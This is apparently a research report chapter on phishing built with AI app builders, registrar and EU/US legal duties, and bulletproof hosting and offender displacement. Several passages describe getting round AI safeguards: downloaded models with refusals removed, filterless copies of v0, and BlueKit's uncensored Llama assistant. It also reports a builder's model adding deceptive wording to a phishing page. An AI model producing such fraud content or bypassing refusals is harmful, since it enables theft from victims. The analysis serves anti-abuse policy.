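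INFERMAL can't show how many honest people such checks drive away, because the researchers counted completed registrations, not people who gave up halfway. ICANN says the restrictions did not appear to deter legitimate customers, while Nosyk and colleagues warn that they might deter people who want a quicker process. A builder could measure the effect directly by requiring a check for a random half of the accounts at a given risk level, then comparing how many honest sites and confirmed frauds each half produced.

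The privacy objection to identity checks is harder to answer with numbers. Someone building a site for a domestic violence support group, or one that criticises a government, may have good reason not to give a company their passport. Stored passports and selfies would also attract thieves, who could use them to pass the same checks elsewhere. ICANN warns that stolen documents could defeat identity checks at registrars.

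Builders can reduce these risks by using an outside verification service that returns only a yes or no and a code unique to the identity document. The code would let the builder recognise a banned person without keeping a copy of their passport. This still requires trust in the service, and an authoritarian government could demand its records. The support group therefore needs a way to publish without showing an identity document, perhaps as a simple information page with no login or card form. A builder can scan such a page like any other and has much less need to know who made it.

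## What must hosts, registrars and builders do about abuse, and do such duties work?

AI app builders largely decide for themselves how hard to look for fraud. Registrars have less choice, because their contracts have required them to act against phishing since April 2024. They have become faster, but they still disable most reported domains too late to protect the typical victim. European Union law requires builders to deal with reports of illegal sites, but it is much less clear whether a builder is liable for a fraudulent page that its own model wrote.

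### What registrars agreed to

ICANN has contracts with every registrar that sells names under generic endings such as .com, .shop and .app, and with the registries that run those endings. Under the old contract, registrars had to publish an abuse contact and investigate reports, but they didn't have to stop the abuse. A tougher version won 94% approval in a vote of registrars, according to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN.

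The new duty covers five kinds of "DNS abuse": phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people from a real site to a fraudulent one) and spam that delivers any of these. The list doesn't include shops that take payment and ship nothing, although one set up to collect card numbers might count as phishing.

A registrar has to act once it has "actionable evidence". ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* defines this as enough readily available information to reasonably conclude that someone is using the domain for abuse. A good report includes a screenshot, the name of the imitated organisation and the page's full URL. If some of this is missing, the registrar still has to investigate and should consider what it can reasonably find out itself, such as the customer's account history and what the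 page shows.

The registrar must then act "promptly" to stop or disrupt the abuse. ICANN sets no deadline and judges each case on its facts, but it gives two examples of acceptable responses. In one, a new customer's five-day-old domain shows only a large bank's login page, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the other, a phishing page appears on city.autobrand.tld, a subdomain belonging to one franchisee of a car dealership. The registrar does not suspend the domain but, within three business days, asks the dealership to remove the page by a set date.

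ICANN stresses that these times are only illustrations and that imminent harm may call for faster action. The average phishing site has had its last victim within two business days, so a registrar could match ICANN's two-day example and still protect almost nobody.

The dealership keeps its domain because a registrar can suspend only the whole domain. Suspension removes the registry's record of where to find the servers for autobrand.tld, so every page, subdomain and email address under the name stops working. The registrar can't remove a single subdomain or page, because the dealership and its web host control those.

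The same limit applies to lovable.app. ICANN's advice suggests reporting a phishing page there to Lovable rather than suspending the whole domain, so for platform subdomains the new duty achieves little more than getting complaints forwarded to the builder.

### Have registrars become faster?

ICANN opened 330 investigations in the first year and oversaw the completion of 27 plans for fixing problems, according to its *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025). By April 2026, it had opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480 of them, contributing to action against more than 25,000 abusive domains, according to ICANN totals given in *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, an article by the registrar NiceNIC. ICANN therefore opened only about 200 investigations in the second year.

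ICANN's best example of such duties working is .top, a domain ending with a long history of abuse. Before 2024, the registry's contract didn't require it to deal with the problem. After ICANN began enforcement, the registry introduced new procedures and acted against hundreds of thousands of domains, and reported abuse under .top fell markedly. The case suggests that an enforceable contract can change a company's behaviour after years of bad publicity have failed to, though some of the offenders may have moved to other endings.

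ICANN closed between 70% and just over 80% of complaints without opening an investigation, according to its *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025). Many had no evidence of abuse, or no sign that anyone had contacted the registrar first. Others concerned country-code domains, which these contracts don't cover, or domains that were already offline. Complaints have since surged. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) counts 4,420 new abuse complaints in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 1,030 over the previous year. CircleID's *ICANN’s New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* reports that ICANN's public data now separate allegations from complaints its staff judge actionable, so outsiders can see how much of such a rise is actionable.

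None of these figures measures how quickly registrars respond to ordinary reports, most of which never reach ICANN. The DNS Research Federation tried to measure this by checking when registrars or registries disabled phishing and malware domains listed on several blocklists. Its *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* reports that the share disabled within 24 hours rose from 11% in September 2024 to 22% in March 2025, and the share disabled within a week rose from 18% to 48%. The average time was eight days, and most registrars disabled fewer than a tenth of their reported domains within a day.

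That is a substantial improvement in six months, but the contract may not be the cause. The measurements began five months after the new duty, so there is no earlier baseline, and DNSRF itself considers it too early to credit the contract. INFERMAL can't provide that baseline because Nosyk and colleagues selected domains that had gone offline within a month.

In some cases, the DNSRF figures also make registrars look slower than they are. DNSRF counted a domain as dealt with only when the name stopped working. If a web host deleted the phishing page, or a registrar got a business to clean up its hacked site, the case still counted as a failure. DNSRF also treats any response after 24 hours as a breach of the contract, but ICANN's advice sets no 24-hour limit.

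*ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, an article from SIDN, the registry for the Dutch domain .nl, is much more positive. It puts the share of abuse reports that led to successful action at 84% before the new rules and 94% by the end of 2024. Both sets of figures could be right if registrars eventually deal with most reports but take weeks over many of them, though DNSRF's 24-hour figure matters more for victims.

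Faster suspension also doesn't stop abusers from buying more domains. Aaron's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand* reports Interisle's finding that five registrars sold half of the generic domains from 2025 that ended up on blocklists. At one registrar, nearly 88% of new registrations were later blocklisted. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* objects that Interisle counts every listed domain as a problem, even some that the blocklists don't tie to anything specific. That could inflate the total, but it is unlikely to explain the 88% rate at a single registrar.

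A registrar like that could answer every report promptly and still sell the same offender another thousand domain names. ICANN seems to have recognised that waiting for complaints is not enough. In April 2026, its staff presented the *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), a plan to look for breaches that complaints and audits may miss.

### Checking an offender's other domains

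The 2024 contract treats each domain separately. If a phisher has 200 domains in one account and someone reports one, the registrar must act on that one but may ignore the other 199. Interisle started from blocklisted domains under three top-level domains and searched for others that the same people had probably registered. For every 100 blocklisted domains, it found another 38 to 63 that the lists had missed.

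ICANN's policy body for generic domain endings, the GNSO, is working on a rule to close this gap. It voted to start in December 2025, and a working group published a draft, GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), the following August. Under the draft, a registrar with actionable evidence against one domain would also have to investigate associated domains. It could look for the same account or customer, similar names, shared servers or other signs of a coordinated campaign. The existing duty to act would apply to each additional abusive domain it found.

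The draft doesn't cover hacked domains, because the owner of a hacked site is not an offender. It also doesn't require registrars to share information with each other, so someone who spreads 200 domains across five registrars might lose only 40 of them. It again uses the word "promptly" instead of setting a deadline in hours. Some members of the group wanted a fixed deadline, but most thought any single deadline would be too long for some cases and too short for others.

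The group also worried that registrars would link unrelated domains. Two domains may share a reseller or a privacy service without sharing an owner, so the draft advises registrars not to assume from one matching detail that the same offender is behind both. Registrars would have to keep records showing what they checked, and ICANN would review the policy after two years.

Registrars don't have to follow any of this yet. CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* reports a 40-day comment period, after which the group planned to start reviewing responses at ICANN's meeting in Bali. The final version then needs approval from the GNSO's council and ICANN's board. A second project, on whether new customers should get immediate access to software for registering names in bulk, is due to start later.

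### What European law requires of a builder

No body like ICANN has a contract with every AI app builder. In the European Union, their duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. The DSA covers any online intermediary that serves users in the EU, wherever the company is based (Hishon, Rennie and colleagues, *Online Safety Regulation*, 2026). It therefore applies to the American companies Vercel and Replit as well as the Swedish company Lovable.

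Under the hosting exemption, a company isn't liable for illegal material it stores for a customer if it doesn't know about it. Once it knows, it must remove the material or block access "expeditiously" to keep the exemption. Like "promptly", "expeditiously" has no fixed time limit. EU law does set a one-hour limit for terrorist content, but that hour starts with an order from an authority, so the host doesn't have to decide whether the content is illegal.

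Hosts must also run a "notice and action" system, which gives anyone an easy way to report specific content as illegal. A sufficiently detailed report can count as knowledge of the illegal content, so a builder that ignores a screenshot and the address of a fake bank page risks losing its protection from liability. Illegal content means anything unlawful under EU or national law, not pages that only break the builder's own rules. A fraudulent shop with an invented name should therefore qualify, even though it probably falls outside ICANN's list.

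The duty to explain removals to customers does not cover deceptive commercial content in high volumes, so a builder may not have to write to the owner of 300 identical fake shops. It would still have to explain the removal to a bakery whose site was taken down for showing a PayPal logo.

The right to appeal depends on what kind of service the builder is. "Online platforms", which spread their users' content to the public, must offer an internal complaints process and cooperate with independent dispute bodies. They must also give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations approved by a national regulator for their expertise. Social networks, marketplaces and app stores are platforms, but a company that only supplies servers for other people's websites generally isn't. A builder with a public gallery of customers' projects looks more like a platform than one that only hosts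 their sites. Lovable may have moved slightly away from the definition when it abolished public projects in April 2026. It still offers appeals, though a small builder that doesn't may be within the law.

EU countries can't impose a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store or look for illegal activity, but a court can order a host to remove a particular page and keep identical copies off its service. Hosts may also scan voluntarily without losing their liability exemption for that reason alone, so Lovable's daily scans are lawful but optional.

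A builder can meet its basic duty by waiting for reports and acting on them quickly. But most victims visit a phishing site before it is on any list, so even an instant response would come too late for them.

### Who is responsible for a page that the model wrote?

The hosting exemption covers information "provided by" the customer, which clearly includes a phishing kit that an offender uploads to Vercel. The exemption is harder to apply to a page that Lovable's model wrote from an offender's one-sentence prompt.

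A builder could argue that the customer chose what to request and whether to publish it, while the model worked automatically and no employee knew about the site. The EU's highest court accepted a somewhat similar argument in 2021, in a case about pirated videos on YouTube. It held that automatically indexing and recommending users' videos didn't by itself give YouTube the kind of active role that would disqualify it from the liability exemption for hosts.

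On the other hand, YouTube didn't make the videos. In L'Oréal v eBay, an earlier case, the same court held that a marketplace can lose its protection for particular offers if it helps sellers improve how those offers look. An AI builder that writes the entire page does far more than that. When Proofpoint tested Lovable in 2025, the model added deceptive wording of its own. Neither judgment concerned generative AI, but the exemption seems most likely to cover what the customer uploaded or pasted in and least likely to cover what the model generated.

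Even if a builder lost the exemption, a victim would still need a claim under national law, for example that the builder's carelessness caused the loss. Records of what the builder's filters blocked and what they let through could be important evidence for either side.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection doesn't cover content that the service was responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing.

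The main argument against protecting builders is based on those two words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it shouldn't cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside it.

The main argument for denying app builders legal immunity for users' content comes from a 2008 appeals court decision about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The court held that a service loses immunity when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com lost it for requiring users to answer questions about, for example, their sex and sexual orientation, but kept it for a blank box where users could write what they liked. A builder whose tool produced a fake Microsoft login page could argue that a login form is lawful, and that the offender supplied both Microsoft's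 name and the plan to deceive. This defence is much weaker if the deceptive wording came from the model rather than the offender.

Courts have ruled differently on related questions. One federal appeals court decided in 2024 that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech, while another decided in 2025 that it did protect Facebook's. A Florida judge let a lawsuit over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead in May 2025, but the company had based its defence on free speech, so the ruling didn't settle how Section 230 applies to AI output.

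If Section 230 applies, it protects builders more than the DSA does, because a host can usually keep its protection even after someone reports a page. But Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property. A bank impersonated by a scam page could therefore sue the builder over its trademark, while a customer who lost money to that page might have no claim. If the page is for an invented shop, there is no trademark owner who could sue.

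### Making platforms share the losses

Some newer laws try to give platforms a financial reason to act. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed on the outline of a Payment Services Regulation. Banks would have to refund customers who were scammed by someone impersonating the bank. A bank could then recover the money from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The regulation still had to be formally adopted and go through a transition period.

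Suppose a bank reports a fake login page on Monday, the builder leaves it up, and a customer loses €5,000 on Wednesday. Under a rule like this, the builder could owe the €5,000, far more than it would pay a reviewer for a few minutes' work. But the rule would have no effect on losses before the report, and the builder could again argue that it is a host and not a platform.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which its parliament passed in February 2025, goes further in that it requires companies in the sectors it covers to take reasonable steps to prevent and detect scams as well as respond to them. Serious failures can bring fines of tens of millions of Australian dollars. But the duties apply only after the government designates a sector, and it planned to begin with banks, telephone companies, social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. Website hosts and app builders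 weren't on that first list, although scammers often need one of the listed services to bring victims to their sites.

### Who checks that builders comply?

Under the DSA, national regulators supervise most hosts, and the regulator in a company's home country normally takes the lead. Lovable's lead regulator is the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority, which shares some of the work with two other agencies. None of the three opened a formal investigation in 2025, according to the authority's annual report, *Verksamhetsrapport 2025* (Bernmalm, 2026). They spent the year mainly on training, procedures and preparation.

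The authority received 174 complaints and judged that 85 described possible breaches. It sent 49 to regulators in other countries, including 35 to Ireland, where many of the largest technology companies have their European offices. People complained mostly that a service had restricted or closed their account without proper reasons, or had handled their objection badly. Such complaints come from customers who think a platform removed too much. Someone who typed a card number into a fake parcel page is more likely to call their bank than to complain to the authority.

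The lack of investigations gave a builder in Sweden little reason in 2025 to expect a penalty for slow takedown, but it doesn't show whether Swedish hosts were doing well. The authority also received only two orders from Swedish courts and agencies to act against illegal content, and seven requests for information.

In 2025 the authority made the Swedish Theft Prevention Association a trusted flagger, which could matter more for phishing. The public can report phishing and investment fraud to the association, which can pass cases on to platforms anywhere in the EU. If Lovable isn't legally a platform, it doesn't have to prioritize those reports, but it would be sensible to do so.

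The European Commission itself supervises services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In September 2025 it asked Apple, Google, Microsoft and Booking.com how they deal with financial scams. That December it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges and failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. Builders below the threshold don't face the same scrutiny or annual risk assessments.

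Transparency reports have so far produced more useful information about phishing than any other part of the DSA. They include Vercel's figures on how many cases it found itself. But a report that leaves out the time from complaint to removal can't show whether a host acted "expeditiously".

### What builders can take from the registrars' experience

Builders can reasonably work to a much stricter deadline than registrars. ICANN avoids a fixed limit partly because suspending a domain can cut off a whole company's website and email. A builder can hide a single project and restore it an hour later, so a mistake does far less damage. Lovable's 24-hour promise is more definite than anything in the ICANN contract. For active phishing, though, a target of an hour or two would better match how quickly people fall victim.

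A takedown deadline must still leave time to review the reported page. Levy (2026), in *Namecheap phishing report data for 2025*, relayed figures from the registrar Namecheap and its sister company Spaceship, which received 432,796 phishing reports in 2025 and confirmed only 27% of them. Some of the rest were probably real phishing sites that had gone offline or were hidden from the reviewer. Even so, a builder that received similar reports and removed every reported page would take down many honest sites. At five minutes each, reviewing that many reports would occupy about 12 people every day of the year. A fast track for reporters with a record of accuracy would make a short deadline easier to meet.

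Checking an offender's other sites should be easier for a builder than for a registrar. The GNSO's draft relies on account details and technical patterns because registrars have little else, while a builder also has the sites' code. Builders can start these checks without waiting for a rule.

Among registrars, ICANN found no standard process for owners of suspended domains to request a review, and some owners had no way to give their side. The faster an app builder suspends sites, the more it needs someone to review owners' appeals.

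A proposal from the NetBeacon Institute, which works on domain abuse, would link the two sets of rules most directly. It would require registrars and registries to add terms to their agreements with customers who offer subdomains to the public, including builders. These customers would have to publish a monitored abuse contact, ban DNS abuse, respond to credible complaints and have a process or technical control to limit abuse. ICANN cites a 2024 Interisle study that traced 454,948 phishing attacks to 750 domains belonging to subdomain providers, so the terms would cover a lot of phishing by reaching only a few hundred companies. Governments support a policy on subdomains, but ICANN hasn't given it priority.

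Those terms would be hard to enforce against a large builder. If Lovable ignored complaints, its registrar's ultimate sanction would be to suspend lovable.app, including every honest site on it, and Lovable would know the registrar was unlikely to do that. The terms could still help against a small host with few legitimate customers. Regulators would need a way to penalize a large builder while leaving its customers' sites online, such as the fines available under the DSA.

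## Where do offenders go when a platform shuts them out?

However strictly regulators control Lovable, a fraudster it refuses can try another builder, run a downloaded model that refuses nothing, or install a phishing kit as people did in 2008. If every refused fraudster did this, victims would get the same fake parcel messages and lose the same amount of money. Honest customers would still face mistaken refusals and identity checks. Investigators would be worse off, because an offender working on a private computer leaves no chat or account history for a builder to examine.

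This objection holds only if offenders can move easily. The best evidence comes from bulletproof hosting, because governments and police have repeatedly tried to shut such hosts down and researchers have tracked the results.

### How bulletproof hosts use legitimate networks

The early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. Because so much crime was concentrated there, other companies could block a whole network or refuse to carry its traffic. Many of these hosts therefore began renting servers from ordinary hosting companies and reselling them to criminals. A phishing site could then share a network with thousands of honest businesses, much as a phishing site on lovable.app does.

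*Under the Shadow of Sunshine* (Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes how easy it was to become a hosting reseller. The researchers applied to two hosting companies under a fake identity with a working phone number. One company texted a code to the number, and the other called, mostly to make a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had servers from both, for $79 and $215 a month. Many cheaper hosting companies also left abuse complaints to their resellers, so a complaint about a phishing site could go to the reseller who had knowingly rented the server to the phisher.

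When a hosting company gives a reseller a block of internet addresses, it may record the assignment in a public register. Alrwais and colleagues used these records to look for bad blocks inside clean networks. They trained a classifier on 14 features, including the age of the block, the reputation of the network around it and how quickly domain names came and went. In testing, the classifier found 98% of the known bad blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were clean.

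They then scanned the internet's address records from December 2015 to August 2016 and flagged 39,000 blocks across 3,200 networks. The share of flagged blocks that were mistakes was probably higher than in the test, where about half of all blocks were bad. Each scan covered about 192,000 blocks and flagged about 20,000. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean blocks, as in testing, about 2,800 of the 20,000 would have been mistakes, or one in seven.

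The version of the classifier used for the scan also missed two thirds of the hosting that the researchers had bought from several bulletproof services to test it. Another version missed only a third, but it wrongly flagged far more clean blocks in testing.

### What the seized records of MaxiDed revealed

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host, and seized more than seven years of its business records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses those records to study how MaxiDed operated.

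MaxiDed ran an online marketplace, with no network of its own, where 14 outside merchants offered servers from legitimate hosting companies and ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse they would allow. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name. When someone placed an order, the merchant rented the server and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. Over the years, the five merchants behind nearly all the abuse-friendly sales used servers from 394 hosting companies.

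Few of those companies could have recognised MaxiDed from the address records. Noroozian and colleagues checked a sample of servers from 22 reputable hosts and found resale records for only 24%, and none of those records named MaxiDed. The merchants had mostly rented the servers as ordinary customers, so a search for suspicious resellers would have missed them.

The service was cheaper than its reputation suggests. A typical virtual server (a share of a physical machine) cost $35 a month if the package allowed abuse and $25 if it didn't. A whole machine cost $146 with abuse allowed and $95 without. Packages in the risk group that phishers used had a median price of about $108. An offender who put 50 phishing sites on such a server in a month would pay about $2 per site, so price alone would deter few large-scale fraudsters.

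MaxiDed's customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company cut the server off, and MaxiDed once charged a customer a $300 "abuse fee" to switch a suspended server back on. Customers coped by renting for short periods, with a median of 31 days for the riskiest uses and about 90 for the safest. Hosting companies cut off only 15% to 23% of the servers early, depending on the type of abuse, while Weebly and Wix removed about 60% of the phishing addresses that FreePhish reported to them, usually within a few hours. An offender who moved to MaxiDed from a builder that removed phishing sites quickly would have paid more but could probably have kept a site online for longer.

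Customers also bought only about a fifth of the 14,931 MaxiDed packages that allowed abuse, so anyone shut out of another host could have found a server there. This supports the displacement objection. But MaxiDed advertised openly on the public web and still had only 6,782 paying customers in seven years, a third of whom never bought a package that allowed abuse. Most offenders evidently preferred to go elsewhere, perhaps because free hosts and hacked websites were easier or cheaper.

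Noroozian and colleagues looked for points where pressure might have put MaxiDed out of business. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-friendly servers it sold, but merchants could have switched to hundreds of others. Two merchants offered 89% of the abuse-friendly packages, but outsiders didn't know these merchants existed. Payment companies had more influence for a while. PayPal became so hard to use that MaxiDed dropped it in early 2018, but by then customers could pay in bitcoin or any of eight newly added cryptocurrencies.

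Raising MaxiDed's costs looked more promising because its profits were thin, but the owners might have kept it running at a loss, as they did in 2017. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and made about $280,000 before paying staff or rent. In 2016 it made $7,111 on revenue of $733,151, so a 1% rise in costs would have wiped out that year's profit. However, the owners also used MaxiDed to get servers for a file-sharing business that earned them about $4.4 million.

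The researchers concluded that the best remaining options were to raise the operators' costs or take down the whole marketplace. A credible threat of prosecution could raise costs by forcing operators to stop advertising openly and to spend more on hiding. But after a takedown, the merchants could move to another marketplace.

### What happened after the sanctions of 2025

In 2025, governments also imposed sanctions on bulletproof hosts. Sanctions make it illegal for people and companies in the sanctioning countries to do business with a host, which should make it harder for the host to rent servers, connect to other networks and receive payments. *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) lists the main cases. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers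 the same week. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July, and all three countries sanctioned Media Land in November. The authorities acted mainly over ransomware and data-stealing software, but bulletproof hosts commonly serve phishers too.

Aeza moved quickly after it was sanctioned. A new network appeared days later, on 10 July, and the security firm Silent Push soon found more than 2,100 addresses on it, some of them previously Aeza's. In October 2026, Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected* traced what had become of the rest. *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of that investigation, reports that Aeza's main network had about 6,400 addresses in late 2022, while Aeza and a related company used more than 137,000 by September 2026. Eleven legal entities held over two thirds of them.

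The sanctions didn't disconnect Aeza, but they may have slowed its growth. Antipov notes that some of the increase may have come before July 2025, and that the investigation doesn't prove criminals use all the addresses. An address count also can't measure how many customers left.

The hosting company Stark Industries had time to prepare for European Union sanctions because its owners learned of them from news reports about 12 days in advance, according to Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025). They moved many of its addresses to a new company in Moldova, and the business took a new name under a Dutch firm. In May 2026 Dutch authorities arrested two men and seized 800 servers, but the security firm ELLIO saw no drop in hostile traffic from the renamed network, according to its *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*. ELLIO counted about 20 attacking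 addresses on the day of the raid and 32 two days later. The addresses belonged to computers searching for weaknesses in other systems, so the count is weak evidence about phishing sites.

Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, has the best evidence on customers. Its analysts followed 2,240 domains belonging to customers of Alexander Volosovik, the man behind Media Land. All were active in April 2026, five months after the sanctions. Late that month Volosovik's service broke down and a criminal forum banned him, and a court record showed he was under house arrest in Moscow. The table, calculated from figures in Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), shows where the domains were in June.

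| Status in June 2026 | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active on servers already linked to Volosovik | 1,156 | 52% |
| Active elsewhere | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

The arrest may not have caused all 801 losses. Offenders abandon phishing domains constantly, and Intel 471 doesn't say how many would have become inactive in two ordinary months. Some customers may also have started again under new names, which this count would not show.

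A seller who had allegedly resold Volosovik's service offered a similar one as a replacement, for $80 per domain. It uses "fast flux", which constantly changes the servers a domain name points to, so blocking any one of them achieves little. Hundreds of domains were soon using it, many for phishing against banks and cryptocurrency companies.

Other customers moved to ordinary companies. Cloudflare received 84 of the 283 domains that moved, more than any other company, and some went to Vercel. Intel 471 stresses that this isn't evidence that the companies were complicit. Offenders move from bulletproof hosts to mainstream ones as well as the other way, so a mainstream host should expect more fraudulent customers after a bulletproof host gets into trouble.

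### When does a careless builder resemble a bulletproof host?

Offenders who leave a strict platform may not need a bulletproof host if an ordinary one responds to abuse reports slowly enough. Silent Push defines bulletproof hosting broadly enough to include any host that "ignores, resists, or otherwise fails to respond to legitimate abuse reports", which would cover several well-known companies. In the FreePhish study, WordPress, Firebase and SharePoint didn't reply to reports and left more than 90% of the phishing addresses online.

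The test used by Spamhaus, which publishes lists of dangerous networks, is whether a company has taken "explicit or tacit actions not to disconnect customers" involved in spam or cybercrime. This is a better test for builders because it separates companies that handle complaints badly from those that have decided to keep the offenders. MaxiDed openly decided to keep them and sold packages that allowed abuse. Virtualine, whose domain the FBI seized in October 2026, advertised hosting for phishing on criminal forums. Martin reports that, according to prosecutors' allegations, Virtualine helped one customer build another site after authorities in three countries complained about the first.

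A builder with two reviewers and a backlog of 3,000 reports isn't doing anything like this. Most of its customers are honest, and it gains little from phishers on free accounts. The comparison is fairer if the builder receives detailed reports about the same paying customer month after month, confirms them and still renews the account. Some companies fall between these cases, acting only when the law forces them to. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* criticises network operators for this attitude towards the hosts they connect to the internet.

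When a phishing page stays up too long, it makes no difference to the person who types in a password whether the host was careless or deliberately sheltered criminals. A careless builder can be harder to defend against. A company can block every address on a known bulletproof network and lose very little, but blocking a popular builder's domain would also block legitimate sites.

### What offenders lose by moving

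An offender shut out of one AI app builder has several alternatives, and each has different drawbacks.

| Alternative | Hosting | Address | Ease | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another free builder | Still free | Still trusted | About the same | About the same |
| A private copy of v0 | Must find a host | Must find one | Must install it and connect a model | No builder sees the requests, but a model provider may |
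| A downloaded model | Must find a host | Must find one | Needs a suitable computer and more testing | Requests stay private |
| A rented kit such as BlueKit | Part of a paid service | Must supply a domain | Ready-made pages | Seller may keep records |
| A commercial website template | Must find a host | Must find one | Some setup | Template seller has a payment record |
| A bulletproof host | Paid | Needs a domain, and the network may have a bad reputation | Must bring a finished site | Police may seize the host's records |

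The easiest option for an offender is to move to another free builder. The offender keeps the free hosting, the HTTPS certificate and an address under a reputable domain, and may only need to open an account and repeat the request. Interisle found that phishing fell on Blogspot and grew on other free hosts, which is consistent with this kind of movement. A ban by one builder is therefore a weak deterrent if similar builders ignore the same abuse.

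Private copies of a builder take more work to use. De la Hoz found copies of v0 on GitHub, along with guides to making similar tools. The copies don't have v0's own filters, but the offender still has to supply a language model. If the model comes from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the model may refuse the same request, and the company can close the account. De la Hoz doesn't report any phishing sites made with these copies, so it's unclear how many offenders use them.

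Offenders who run a downloaded model without safeguards avoid the model provider as well as the platform. In the PHISHGEN tests, such models answered nearly every request but usually produced pages that didn't work. That disadvantage will probably shrink, because the best downloadable models improve every few months and one person can remove the refusals from a model and share the result.

BlueKit, a rented phishing kit, includes an AI assistant that runs by default on a version of Meta's Llama model with its refusals removed, according to Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026). Researchers who gained access to the kit asked the assistant to plan a fake Microsoft 365 message for a company's head of security. It returned an outline with placeholders for the links and QR code, and the wording still needed editing. The menu also listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the researchers couldn't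 use them without further setup.

BlueKit's ready-made pages are a better substitute for an app builder than its assistant is. It had more than 40 templates in April 2026. By September it covered 97 brands in 176 variants, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026). Customers choose a brand, buy or connect a domain, and manage the stolen data from one screen. The kit also records cookies after the victim logs in, which an ordinary page from an app builder doesn't do. An offender who wants to take over well-protected accounts may therefore have preferred BlueKit to an app builder from the start.

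However, CloudSEK's *BlueKit Phishing-as-a-Service (PhaaS)* describes a subscription that BlueKit's customers have to pay. They also have to supply a domain, which probably lacks the reputation of lovable.app. They depend on a criminal seller, who might cheat them or, like MaxiDed's owners, lose their records to the police. As with older kits, their sites share code that defenders can learn to recognise.

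Some rented phishing services barely need a fake website. In device-code phishing, the offender starts a login and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's real page, which lets the offender into the account. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security firm Huntress saw about 15 times as many of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, and linked much of the activity to rented phishing services. Nobody has shown that stricter app builders pushed offenders towards this method, and offenders would have enough reason to adopt it anyway because it bypasses many login checks.

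Scammers can build sites without AI or criminal suppliers. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*, describes more than 100 dubious sites that charged up to $2,000 a year for AI tools. The sites were made from an ordinary website starter kit that includes user accounts and billing and costs $249, or about $2.50 per site if spread over 100 sites. The kit's seller has no more reason to suspect a customer than an AI app builder has to suspect a user who asks for a subscription page. But the sites shared files and had similar developer email addresses, which helped investigators connect them.

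Offenders can also combine these alternatives. Someone blocked by v0 can write the page with a downloaded model and upload it to a free host. They keep the trusted address and lose only some convenience. They lose much more if the host also recognises the page and takes it down. How much a ban hinders offenders therefore depends on whether it covers writing the site, hosting it or both.

### How complete is displacement?

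Offenders shut out of one platform can apparently move to another easily, but not all of them appear to do so. Bulletproof hosts have survived sanctions, arrests and seizures, and MaxiDed offered far more servers than it could sell. But a host's survival doesn't prove that all of its customers stayed in business. Only about one in eight of the domains belonging to Volosovik's customers visibly moved within two months, while more than a third disappeared for unknown reasons.

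Displacement is probably most complete among experienced offenders who run many sites, because they can spread the cost of a server or a rented kit across those sites and already know where to buy one. A novice who chose a builder because it was free and required no programming loses more by being shut out, and might give up after two refusals or find a more permissive builder. Novices matter because AI app builders have made fraud possible for them, but none of these studies measures how many quit.

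Even if every offender moved to another host, the number of victims could rise or fall. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, about 62% of a typical phishing site's victims visited before anyone detected it. If a builder removed every site at the moment of detection, a site that would otherwise reach 100 victims would reach about 62. If the builder banned the offenders and they moved to a host that never responds, each new site could reach all 100. The ban would then reduce the number of victims only if fewer than about 62% of the sites reappeared. In practice, the new sites might reach fewer than 100 victims each, because Google's browser warnings covered a much larger share of phishing sites outside free builders.

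To learn where offenders go, researchers would need to track offenders rather than sites. Builders could help by sharing the Telegram accounts and other destinations for stolen data that they find in confirmed phishing projects. If a destination that Lovable banned in March appeared on Replit in April, that would clearly be displacement. If most destinations never reappeared, some offenders would probably have stopped, though others might have opened new accounts to receive the data.

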